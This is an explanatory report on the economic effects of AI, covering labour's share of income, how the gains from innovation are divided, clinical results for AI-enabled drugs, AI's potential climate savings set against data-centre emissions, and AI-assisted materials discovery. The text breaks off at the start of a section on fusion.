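Even within one occupation, the effect on pay depends on which tasks machines take over. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, explain that pay rises when machines take the simple tasks, because the remaining work needs more expertise and fewer people can do it, and falls when machines take the expert tasks, because more people then qualify for the job. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate*, conclude from their model that pay will grow faster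 than GDP for people whose work is essential to building AI and fall for those whom AI replaces.

### What inventors keep

Lower prices help people whether or not they have a job. How much they help depends on how much of an invention's value its owner can keep. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (NBER, 2004) reports William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of that value between 1948 and 2001. They captured about 7% in the first year, but that share shrank by about 20% a year as rivals copied or improved on the invention, falling below 1% after ten years. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices.

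Investors have overestimated the share of value that innovators keep before. Technology companies gained about $6 trillion in market value between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense if innovators could keep 90% of the value they created. On Nordhaus's estimates, the gain should have been about $400 billion.

The 2.2% is an average, and a few large AI companies could keep more. Data centres cost so much that few newcomers can enter. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading company might also extend its lead. An AI company that invents drugs can patent them, and NBER notes that drug makers may keep a large part of what their inventions are worth because their patents are strong.

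The leading AI companies are close rivals for now, however. Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the same famous conjecture on the same day, and the cost of getting a given result from AI has been falling quickly. Ando, Bessen and Wang found that firms' returns on research have roughly doubled since the 1970s, but even doubling Nordhaus's figure would leave innovators with only about 4% of the value of their inventions. Their share therefore seems likely to stay small as long as several companies can build similar systems. If only one could, the historical average would be a poor guide.

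Workers may not get a large share of the gains even if inventors get a small one. Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment, so his figure leaves out the normal return earned by owners of chips, buildings and land. If machines did all the work, the labour share would head towards zero even if competition wiped out inventors' extra profits. Anyone who owned nothing and could not earn a wage would need help to buy even very cheap goods.

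### The American labour share in 2026

American workers received 49.6% of gross domestic income in pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The year 2026 is on course to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. A separate measure, covering only nonfarm businesses, fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. It was above 64% as late as 2001, according to Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026).

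Investors gained only part of the share of income that labour lost. Computers and software wear out quickly, so replacing them takes a growing part of output. Profits, interest and rents, after allowing for replacement costs and taxes, rose from about 17% of net income in 2000 to 22.6%, about half as many percentage points as the labour share lost.

AI cannot explain most of the decline in workers' share of income, which began in the 1970s and sped up in the 2000s. Economists also blame global trade, weaker unions and the rise of very large, productive companies. The recent drop has more to do with profits, which reached a record 13.2% of domestic income in the third quarter, up from 9% in the year before the pandemic. This suggests that companies are not yet passing their gains on to customers.

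Pay can rise even as the labour share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Automation raises wages while the labour share is above that level and reduces them once it is below, lowering the share in both cases. American productivity has risen 66% since the end of 2000 and real hourly pay 25%. Part of that gap exists because the two figures are adjusted with different inflation measures. If both used the same measure, the fall in the labour share over that period implies that pay would have risen about 37%.

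More recent pay figures are weaker. Real weekly earnings hardly changed in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). Marginal Revolution considers the combination of slow pay growth, a shrinking labour share and ordinary economic growth the hardest to fix.

### Wealth forecasts and the economists' letter

Wealth could become concentrated sooner than income, because share prices rise as soon as investors expect profits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median forecast was that the richest tenth of Americans would hold 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050 under the "rapid" AI scenario, which economists thought unlikely. Their share was last 80% in 1939. If investors are overestimating the profits AI companies can keep, as they did with internet companies in the 1990s, some of this wealth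 would disappear when share prices fell.

In the rapid scenario, respondents expected the proportion of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, and they attributed about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. About 72% of the economists supported retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation, but they saw only a 10% chance that the government would provide it.

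In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel Prize winners, signed a four-sentence open letter on these dangers. They said AI could bring "major gains in living standards" and large-scale job losses, and asked leaders to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society" (Associated Press, 2026). The letter is better evidence of how seriously economists take the risk than of how likely it is. Trammell and Korinek doubt that steering could work forever, because keeping machines from replacing people would mean giving up more and more output.

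### Health gains spread differently

Health gains can spread more evenly than income, because one person can own a thousand times as many shares as another but can't benefit from a thousand times as many courses of antibiotics. A country that loses jobs to AI could therefore still benefit from medicines that AI helps to invent. Sulfa drugs, which were cheap and unpatented, spread widely within a few years, though not evenly.

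A new patented drug would probably spread more slowly, because its maker can charge a high price until rivals are allowed to copy it. Benjamin Jones expects AI to make diagnosis much cheaper, but nurses and other staff would still have to care for patients. If AI raises pay for hands-on work, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, hospital care could become more expensive even as advice became almost free.

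### What would show which route dominates

Wages and prices for specific kinds of work would be more informative than the labour share alone. Almost all the differences between the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues appear after 2027. If scarce human work is raising incomes, pay should rise much faster in hands-on jobs than in office jobs, and displaced office workers should find new jobs within a few months. If the extreme scenario is right about displacement, unemployment among office workers should rise far above today's rate of about 3%.

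If lower prices are spreading the gains, the prices of AI services and of the goods that AI helps to make should fall about as fast as the cost of producing them. Spending on AI should stay a small part of the economy even as people use it more. This happened with computers, on which American business investment has peaked at about 4% of GDP. Profits should fall back towards their earlier share of income as rivals catch up. If AI companies' profits stayed high for ten years after competitors had matched their products, Nordhaus's 2% would no longer be a good guide, and who owned the companies would matter much more.

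## New medicines

A new medicine can help people who gain nothing from faster economic growth, but it must first pass years of tests, and most candidates fail. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cites an estimate that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion.

### From target to approval

A drug project begins with a target, usually a protein that researchers believe helps cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then adjust it until it is potent, safe and stable in the body. The company tests it in cells and animals, then in people in three phases.

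| Stage | What happens | Time | Share that move on | Where AI can help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Researchers find a target and a molecule | about 6 years | about 35% | Choosing targets, designing molecules |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people take it, to check safety and dose | several months | 70% | Designing safer molecules |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work | several months to 2 years | 33% | Choosing targets and patients |
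| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients compare it with the alternative | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | Finding patients, checking data |
| Review | A regulator decides whether the company may sell it | 6 to 12 months | about 90% | Preparing documents |

The figures for the three phases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), via AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The six-year figure for discovery comes from Reuters' *Takeda deepens AI drug discovery push with $1.7 billion Iambic deal*. The 35% is a 2010 estimate by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly.

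About 6 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials reach patients. This figure is the product of the success rates for the trial phases and regulatory review. Industry estimates are usually about 8 in 100, with a lower success rate for phase 1 and a rate above half for phase 3.

The three phases take seven years at most, but clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Companies also wait between trials while they analyse results, raise money and plan the next one. These gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). The institute belongs to IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers.

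Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether a drug helps patients. A molecule can act on its target exactly as designed and still fail because the target matters little in people with the disease. AI has helped most with designing molecules. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that most AI-enabled programmes use it for this, typically for a target that biologists already knew.

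Predicting what happens inside a patient is much harder. Michael Levitt, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, said in 2026 that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of people (City News Service, *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*, 2026). Even single cells are hard to predict. In a 2025 study described by MedCity News, none of the largest AI models of cell behaviour beat a trivial baseline at predicting how a cell would respond to a change the models had not seen in training.

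Santoro (2026) argues that searching for molecules was never the costly, failure-prone part of making a medicine. This understates how often projects fail early, since about two-thirds end before human trials, but those failures are cheap.

### The clinical record so far

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), the first analysis of such drugs in trials, covered companies built around AI and found that 80% to 90% of their molecules succeeded in phase 1. By December 2023, 21 of 24 had succeeded, according to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*. The success rate in phase 2 was about 40%.

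The investment data firm PitchBook compared these results with industry averages of 40% to 65% in phase 1 and 29% in phase 2. It forecast that a drug's chance of getting from first trial to approval could rise from about 8% to 18%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. The forecast comes almost entirely from multiplying the gains in the two phases. The AI companies' success rate was about 1.6 times the average in phase 1 and about 1.4 times in phase 2, which together make approval about 2.2 times as likely.

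The phase 1 result is unlikely to be luck. If the true success rate were 65%, the chance of 21 or more successes in 24 attempts would be only about 1 in 75. But the phase 2 result rests on just ten completed trials. Even at an ordinary success rate of 29%, the chance of four or more successes in ten trials would be about one in three. City News Service also describes 40% as comparable to the rate for traditional drugs, so the apparent advantage depends on which average is used for comparison.

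The IQVIA figures from 2026 avoid some of these problems because they compare small companies' AI-enabled drugs with other drugs from companies of the same kind and size. Roland reports that 75% of the AI-enabled drugs succeeded in phase 1 over the latest three years, well above the rate for the others. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few drugs had finished phase 3 to compare. Roland finds the phase 2 result encouraging, because if AI were only helping weak drugs pass phase 1, AI-enabled drugs would fail more often in phase 2. This reasoning is sound, and it implies that a small company's AI-enabled drug has a better overall chance of success, unless the gain disappears in phase 3.

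IQVIA included only programmes where it could verify the use of AI, so the sample is small. Success rates across the industry did not change from the year before. Ren Feng, co-chief executive of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, also says that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials.

Several AI-enabled drugs have failed in the same ways as other drugs. The company Recursion used AI to analyse images of cells and chose an existing compound, REC-994, to treat a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. The drug met its safety goal in phase 2, but longer-term data showed no lasting improvement, and Recursion dropped it in May 2025, according to MedCity News. Bilodeau reports that a drug from Verge Genomics for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get beyond an early trial. The software company Schrödinger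 stopped testing a drug in August 2025 after two deaths linked to the treatment, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs.

### Rentosertib

Insilico's rentosertib is probably the best test of AI-led discovery, because the company used AI both to find the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine (2026) says the disease affects about 5 million people, who typically survive three to four years.

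In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could blow out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the top dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. The result is promising, but each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have changed the averages considerably.

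The phase 3 trial of rentosertib began in September 2026. At 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics, 320 patients will receive either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. Zuojun Xu, the doctor leading the trial, expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well.

AI shortened the beginning of this process. Insilico went from target to candidate in 18 months. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) gives three to four years for traditional methods. Insilico therefore saved about two years, but the final trial alone will take about three.

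### Zasocitinib and the dispute over labels

The drug company Takeda is closer to selling a medicine that many people credit to AI. Its pill zasocitinib treats psoriasis, a skin disease, by blocking a protein called TYK2. Takeda submitted results from nearly 3,000 patients, and the FDA is due to decide whether to approve it in the first quarter of 2027. In the two main trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo. In June 2026 it also beat an approved rival, completely clearing the skin of more than 2.5 times as many patients.

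BioSpace described Takeda's psoriasis pill, which beat BMS' Sotyktu in a head-to-head trial, as "AI-designed". Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI greatly increased the number of compounds researchers could design and screen. But Peter Tummino, head of research at Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for a compound that Nimbus identified in 2020.

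Nimbus and Schrödinger mainly used physics-based simulation, which calculates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, combined with machine learning. According to IntuitionLabs, they began around 2016 with a target that other scientists had already validated. Approval would show that computers can help design an excellent drug, but it would reveal little about what today's AI adds. The timeline is a better guide to how long the rest of the process takes, since Nimbus found the compound about seven years before the FDA's decision.

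The dispute also affects whether any AI drug already has approval. In September 2026 state media reported that China's regulator had conditionally approved Mprosevir, a COVID-19 drug. Its developers at Westlake University used a laboratory method to narrow a library of 49 billion compounds to more than 100 promising ones, according to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. An AI model cut these to nine in a few days, six of which worked well. The developers finished clinical trials three and a half years after finding the candidate. That is very fast, but COVID-19 patients usually recover within weeks, so a trial can measure the benefit quickly.

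### Isomorphic Labs

Investors are funding AI drug development before trial results are available. Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company Alphabet created in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, raised $5 billion in November 2026. It has now raised at least $7.7 billion without disclosing a drug in human trials, according to BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C*. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports positive results from work before human trials, for its own programmes and its partners'.

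Demis Hassabis, the founder of Isomorphic Labs and chair of Google DeepMind, said in January that he expected its first drug trials by the end of 2026. In November he declined to give a new date and promised more news in 2027, according to NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round*. He wants a system that can "do hundreds of drugs a year", while companies worldwide launched 79 new drugs in 2025. For 200 of Isomorphic's drugs to reach patients each year, more than 1,100 would have to enter trials annually, even at the 18% success rate PitchBook hopes for.

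Drug companies have been more cautious than Isomorphic's investors. Singh notes that in several 2025 AI partnerships with headline values above $5 billion, drug companies paid only 2% up front, with the rest depending on later success.

### Faster discovery or better odds

AI could increase the supply of medicines by finding drug candidates sooner or by finding ones more likely to work. To compare the two, suppose that discovery takes six years, trials and review take ten, and companies launch 75 new drugs a year, the middle of the IQVIA Institute's forecast range.

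If discovery took no time, each drug would arrive six years sooner. The projects now in laboratories would enter trials immediately, so six years' worth of launches, or 450 drugs, would come early. Launches would then return to 75 a year, because companies would be starting as many projects as before, with the same odds of success.

If phase 2 success rose from 29% to 45% and nothing else changed, 55% more drugs would be approved, or about 116 a year. Each would still take as long to develop.

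| | Years from start to approval | New drugs a year | Extra drugs after 10 years | Extra drugs after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 16 | 75 | none | none |
| Discovery takes no time | 10 | 75, after a one-time rush | 450 | 450 |
| 45% succeed in phase 2 | 16 | 116 | about 410 | about 1,240 |

The last two columns count from the year each change first affects launches. Faster discovery is ahead for about the first 11 years, and better odds are ahead after that.

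Instant discovery would probably also let companies start more projects. But to get 41 extra drugs a year that way, they would have to put 55% more candidates through every phase, with the extra patients and money that requires. Better odds in phase 2 would add cost only from phase 3 onwards. The 45% success rate in phase 2 is hypothetical, though, and IQVIA's figures so far show no improvement in that phase. There is much better evidence that AI speeds up discovery. Reuters reports that Iambic, which combines AI with automated laboratories, says it can get to trials in under two years.

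### Antibiotics that nobody buys

AI is well suited to designing antibiotics, because researchers can test a molecule directly on the bacteria that cause the disease. In 2025 a team led by James Collins at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used generative AI to design more than 36 million possible compounds. The team made a few, and two worked in infected mice, one against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and the other against MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus.

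Trials of antibiotics can be short, since patients often recover within days. The main obstacle to new antibiotics is low revenue, because doctors hold them in reserve and each patient takes them only briefly. The American company Achaogen won FDA approval for an antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later. Even if AI made discovery free, a company like Achaogen would have to pay for trials, manufacturing and years of safety monitoring out of tiny sales.

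Governments can fix this by paying companies to keep an antibiotic available. Since 2022, England's health service has paid a fixed yearly fee for two antibiotics, however many patients use them. The PASTEUR Act, a bill first introduced in the US Congress in 2020, would set up similar contracts. England alone is too small a market to make up for the missing sales, so the American market matters far more to companies deciding whether to develop AI-designed antibiotics.

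### Shortening the trials

Each patient in rentosertib's final trial takes the drug for one year, but the results will take about three years, largely because hospitals need time to recruit 320 people. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) lists slow enrolment, long trials and the gaps between them as the main causes of delay in drug development. AI can search medical records for suitable patients, help design trials and monitor the data. If such tools cut two years from recruitment and the gaps between trials, they would save as much time as AI saved in rentosertib's discovery.

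Simpler trials would help too. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial tested COVID-19 treatments on patients in ordinary hospitals, with little extra paperwork for their doctors. It showed in about 100 days that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths. Cases were unusually plentiful, but other trials could copy the design.

Regulators can also accept an early sign of benefit, called a surrogate endpoint, instead of waiting for the outcome that matters to patients. For example, a cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink rather than how long patients live. This saves years but can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would prevent deaths. A large trial then found that some of these drugs increased deaths.

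Faster reviews can save less than a year. The FDA created a priority voucher programme to cut some reviews to one or two months, but the programme may be winding down, according to BioSpace.

Levitt suggests a more radical change and "would not be surprised" if phase 3 results were predictable within five years. Regulators would first need proof that the predictions were reliable, which would require comparing them with the results of many completed trials. Even ten years of correct predictions for psoriasis would not prove much about the accuracy of predictions for Alzheimer's.

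### What longer life is worth

Economists value longer life by how much money people give up to avoid small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept $1,300 less a year for a safer job, and on average this prevents one death among them. Together they give up $13 million to save one life, which is roughly what American government agencies use as the "value of a statistical life." Spread over 40 remaining years, that is about $325,000 per year of life.

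Half a percentage point of extra growth a year for ten years would make income about 5% higher. For an American with an income of $90,000, that is $4,500 a year, or $180,000 over 40 years. On these figures, one extra year of life is worth nearly twice that total. Discounting future benefits by 3% a year, as economists often do, hardly changes the comparison.

Studies of the past reach similar conclusions. William Nordhaus estimated in 2002 that Americans' longer lives over the twentieth century were worth about as much as all the growth in their other consumption. Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel calculated in 2006 that gains in life expectancy after 1970 were worth about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly half of GDP. Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in 2007 that health should matter more as countries get richer, because each extra purchase adds less to a rich person's happiness, while an extra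 year of life gives them more time to enjoy what they buy.

The estimates come mostly from people of working age facing small risks, and a year added at 85 in poor health may be worth less to the person living it. They also depend on what people can afford to pay, so they are lower for poor people's lives, which is a good reason not to use them to decide whose diseases to cure. Still, the gap is large enough that a modest medical success could improve living standards more than a noticeable rise in growth.

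### Better drugs and the end of most disease

The five conditions for a benefit to arrive give very different answers for the various promises that people make about AI and medicine.

| Condition | A better drug for a known target | A new antibiotic | Cures for most diseases within a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can already do the work | Yes, for design | Yes, for design | No, it cannot yet say reliably which targets matter |
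| A missing invention is the obstacle | Usually | Partly | For many diseases, but not all |
| Tests can be quick | Depends on the disease | Yes | No |
| Someone will pay | Yes, in rich countries | Not without new contracts | Unknown |
| Governments and users will act | Usually | Unknown | Unknown |

Better drugs for known targets are the safest of these promises. AI has already shortened drug design, and trials can show within months that a drug with a large effect, like zasocitinib, works. Several more such drugs a year would greatly benefit the patients who get them.

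Amodei's forecast of curing most diseases within a decade leaves little time to test new drugs. A drug that enters its first trial at the end of 2026 and takes ten years to test would arrive at the end of 2036, just as the forecast period ends. Most cures within that period would therefore have to come from drugs already in trials, or from trials much shorter than today's. If, for illustration, 100 AI-enabled drugs were in human trials today, about 8 would reach patients at ordinary success rates, and about 18 at the rate PitchBook hopes for.

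Curing a single disease would also lengthen life less than people might expect. Demographers estimate that eliminating every cancer death would add only about three years to American life expectancy. Treatments for other major causes of death, such as heart disease and dementia, are slow to test. One trial of an Alzheimer's drug began in 2020 in people who had no symptoms yet. It treats each person for about four years, because it takes that long to see whether their memory declines more slowly.

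## Climate change, clean energy and weather forecasts

People can already buy much of the technology that would cut emissions, whereas many diseases still lack good drugs. Solar power costs about 90% less than it did in 2010, and in most countries a new solar or wind farm is now the cheapest way to produce more electricity. Amodei expects AI to make emissions cuts cheap. In electricity that has nearly happened without AI, and the pace of cuts now depends mostly on how fast people build.

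### Where an invention is missing

Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries that store a few hours of power are already on sale, so the obstacle is installing and connecting them. In 2023 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, counted at least 3,000 gigawatts of renewable projects waiting for a grid connection. A new high-voltage line can take 5 to 15 years to plan and build. Elsewhere the obstacle is money. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023, according to *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025).

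AI can help a little with the grid. Power lines can safely carry more current on cold, windy days, and software can use sensors and weather forecasts to calculate how much more. The IEA estimates that wide use of existing AI could unlock 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity, which is useful but small compared with the queue of projects waiting to connect to the grid.

Emissions from steel, cement and long-distance flight are harder to cut. Steelmakers use coal to strip the oxygen from iron ore, and hydrogen can do the same job but costs more. Cement makers heat limestone, which gives off carbon dioxide as it turns into lime, so more than half of their emissions would remain even if the heat came from clean energy. A kilogram of jet fuel holds about 40 times as much energy as a kilogram of the best batteries on the market. Grids that run mostly on wind and sun will also need a cheap way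 to store electricity for weeks, and nobody has built a fusion power station.

Stern and colleagues cite a 2021 IEA estimate that almost half of the cuts needed to reach net zero emissions by 2050 will come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. The IEA lowered that figure to about 35% in 2023. Even at the lower share, AI-driven invention could matter a great deal for emissions in the 2040s. It matters much less for the next ten years, because new energy technologies, like electric motors before them, often take decades to reach the market.

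### Savings from AI that already exists

*Energy and AI* (IEA, 2025) estimates how much carbon dioxide emissions would fall if firms and households everywhere adopted uses of AI that already work somewhere. The estimate starts from case studies, which found that software that controls heating and cooling saves around 10% of the energy a building uses for them, better routes and driving save 5% to 10% of a vehicle's fuel, and a better fuel mix can raise the efficiency of cement production by more than 2%. If whole sectors adopted these uses, they would emit 1,400 million tonnes less carbon dioxide in 2035, according to the report's chapter *AI and climate change*. That is 4% of the 35,000 million tonnes that came from burning fuel in 2024. The report also puts the reduction at about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035, the figure given in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"*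 (2025).

The IEA does not predict that this will happen. It sees "no momentum" towards such wide use and thinks the effect in 2035 could be marginal. Its update, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026), puts the possible saving at 13.5 exajoules, about what Indonesia uses in a year and 3% of the world's final energy consumption. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest barrier was a lack of digital skills. Many electricity companies also have a reason to spend on equipment rather than software, because regulators let them earn a return on equipment.

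Stern and colleagues get a much larger estimate from three sectors: electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. They graded each low-carbon product on five-step scales for price, appeal and how easily people can get it. They matched every combination of grades to a point on an S-shaped adoption curve, based on how similar products had spread in the past. Then they judged what the grades would be in 2035 with and without AI.

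| Sector | What AI does | Emissions saved in 2035 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Gets up to 20% more output from solar and wind farms | 1,800 |
| Meat and dairy | Makes substitutes tastier, and in the higher case as cheap as the originals | 900 to 3,000 |
| Cars | Fills more seats through shared travel, makes electric cars cheaper and easier to charge | 500 to 600 |
| Total | | 3,200 to 5,400 |

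The two largest estimates in the table look optimistic. AI can't increase the amount of sunlight, so most of the extra electricity would have to come from power that grid operators now throw away when lines are full or demand is low. Most large grids waste less than a tenth of their solar and wind output. If a grid wasted 10% and AI recovered all of it, output would rise by about 11%, not 20%.

The highest figure for meat and dairy assumes that substitutes take 27% to 50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8% to 14% without AI. But American sales of plant-based meat fell in 2023 and 2024. The method also converts judgements such as "AI will improve the taste by one grade" directly into tonnes of emissions, and Stern and colleagues have not made the underlying data public. Earlier estimates have a different weakness, because Microsoft and Google, which sell AI, each helped produce one.

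The estimated saving is only about 200 million tonnes for electric cars alone and close to zero for the spread of solar and wind farms, because those products already sell well on price.

Efficiency software meets most of the five conditions for a benefit to arrive. AI can already do the work, it needs no new invention, installing it is quicker than building a power station, and lower energy bills often cover the cost. The remaining condition is that firms and governments act, which is uncertain.

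### Data centres and the rebound effect

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI and most other online services, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. They will use about 950 in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA put their emissions at 180 million tonnes in its 2025 report and now expects about 350 million in 2035. An article by IEA staff in the Italian energy magazine RiEnergia puts the figure at 500 million if AI spreads rapidly.

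The table compares those emissions with the IEA's estimated saving of 1,400 million tonnes, depending on how much of the saving people achieve.

| Share of the saving achieved | Saved in 2035 (million tonnes) | Net effect if data centres emit 350 million | Net effect if they emit 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,400 | 1,050 saved | 900 saved |
| Half | 700 | 350 saved | 200 saved |
| A quarter | 350 | none | 150 added |
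| A tenth | 140 | 210 added | 360 added |

AI would offset the emissions of data centres if people achieve between a quarter and a little over a third of the IEA's full saving. This calculation overstates AI's emissions, because data centres also store photographs and stream films. Counting only the growth in data centre emissions since the 2025 report, the share needed falls to between 12% and 23%. But Stern and colleagues also consider a faster build-up of AI in which data centres emit up to 1,600 million tonnes, which would exceed even the full saving.

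The best case in the table saves about 3% of today's emissions. On these figures, AI is not a large part of either the climate problem or its solution, at least with current tools.

These figures leave out the rebound effect: when a machine becomes more efficient, it costs less to run, so people use it more. Suppose route-planning software cuts the fuel a driver needs for each kilometre by 10%, and the driver travels 3% further because driving is cheaper. Fuel use falls to 0.9 × 1.03, or 92.7% of what it was, so the saving is 7.3% instead of 10%. If rebound cancelled a quarter of all the savings in the table, offsetting 350 million tonnes would require achieving a third of those savings instead of a quarter.

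Rebound can also wipe out a saving. The IEA gives the example of self-driving cars, which could drive very efficiently and still raise emissions if they drew passengers from buses and trains. AI computing is a clearer case. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, partly because people now give AI much longer tasks.

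Economic growth has a similar effect. Spencer and colleagues estimate that if AI raised world GDP by 1.3% to 3.8% by 2035, energy demand would be 6 to 19 exajoules higher. The top of that range is more than the 13.5 exajoules that efficiency software could save, though they warn against simply adding such uncertain estimates together.

Explosive growth would outpace gains in energy efficiency. Since 2000 the world's energy demand has grown 1.9% a year while GDP has grown 3.3%. If that ratio held, an economy growing 10% a year would use nearly 6% more energy every year, doubling its use in about 12 years. Emissions would then depend on whether people could build clean power stations that fast.

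### New materials

Several of the missing inventions are materials, such as a battery without scarce metals or a cheaper catalyst for making hydrogen. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted more than 2 million crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had identified before. About 380,000 of them looked stable enough to be worth making. GNoME estimates a crystal's energy, which indicates whether its atoms would stay in place or break up into simpler compounds. Chemists still have to find a way to make each crystal and a use for it.

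Many of the predicted crystals may also not exist in the predicted form. In a disordered crystal, atoms of different elements share the same positions at random. The calculations behind these tools usually give every atom a fixed place, so a known disordered material can look like a new, orderly one. Johannes Margraf of the University of Bayreuth trained a model on measured crystals instead, and its results suggested that 80% to 84% of GNoME's 380,000 would be disordered, according to Winsome Marketing's blog. That would still leave more than 60,000 candidates, but identifying them would take further work.

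Microsoft used its AI model MatterGen to design a very hard material, made the resulting compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and presented it as new. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) found that the compound matched a disordered one that chemists had described in 1971 and that was in MatterGen's training data. The older compound resists compression slightly better.

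Robots could in principle do the checking. In an experiment published in 2023, A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, attempted to make 58 compounds in 17 days. Its team reported making 41 of them, according to Chemistry World, but a critique the following year concluded that none of the 41 was new. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, conceded in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* that a person could analyse the samples better than the software had.

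The dispute ended in a correction to the original paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound because it had been in the training data and rechecked the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and calling four inconclusive. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science. A robot that makes about 60% of what it attempts, without help, is still an achievement. It speeds up the making of materials, but the experiment did not show that it discovers new ones.

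The newest models have not changed this yet. Discovered Materials, a start-up that looks for materials for computer chips, gave leading AI models several days on each of five open problems in the field, and they made little progress, according to Fernholz's *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems*. One of its founders said that such problems are harder to specify than mathematical ones, which have a definite yes-or-no answer. In the company's benchmark, AI proposed more than 500 materials that passed computer screening, but only one came with a recipe that looked plausible enough to try, according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026).

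Jonathan Godwin, who runs Orbital Industries, says that as of May 2026 no company in any industry was selling an AI-designed molecule. He has an interest in that claim because Orbital plans to be the first, and companies have long used computer models to adjust alloys and plastics. Orbital's product is a cooling liquid for AI chips, made without the long-lasting "forever chemicals" that regulators are restricting. *Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's AI screened hundreds of thousands of candidates, that chemists have made a family of them, and that chip companies are testing them. Orbital hopes to start selling the liquid in 2027. Godwin says that developing such a fluid used to take ten years and $100 million, and that Orbital did it in months.

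The coolant has a rich customer who needs it urgently, and it does not have to pass clinical trials. New cement has no such customer, and builders want decades of evidence that a structure will stand. They also buy on price, so someone would have to pay extra for the clean version, or a government would have to tax the dirty one. Better batteries are in between, because carmakers will pay for them. Spencer and colleagues report that AI helped an American laboratory find a battery material that might need about 70% less lithium, after a search that took days instead of years. Turning such a material into a cheap battery that lasts ten years still takes a lot of ordinary testing.

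AI can do the first step of materials research, and the lack of a needed invention is holding back several industries. It is unknown how much sooner finished materials arrive as a result, because MIT disowned the only study that claimed to measure this inside a company.

### Fusion

Fusion power stations would join light atomic nuclei together, as the sun does, and produce electricity without emitting carbon dioxide. The most common design, the tokamak, uses magnets to hold a ring of gas, called a plasma, at more than 100 million degrees. The plasma wobbles and can escape within thousandths of a second.

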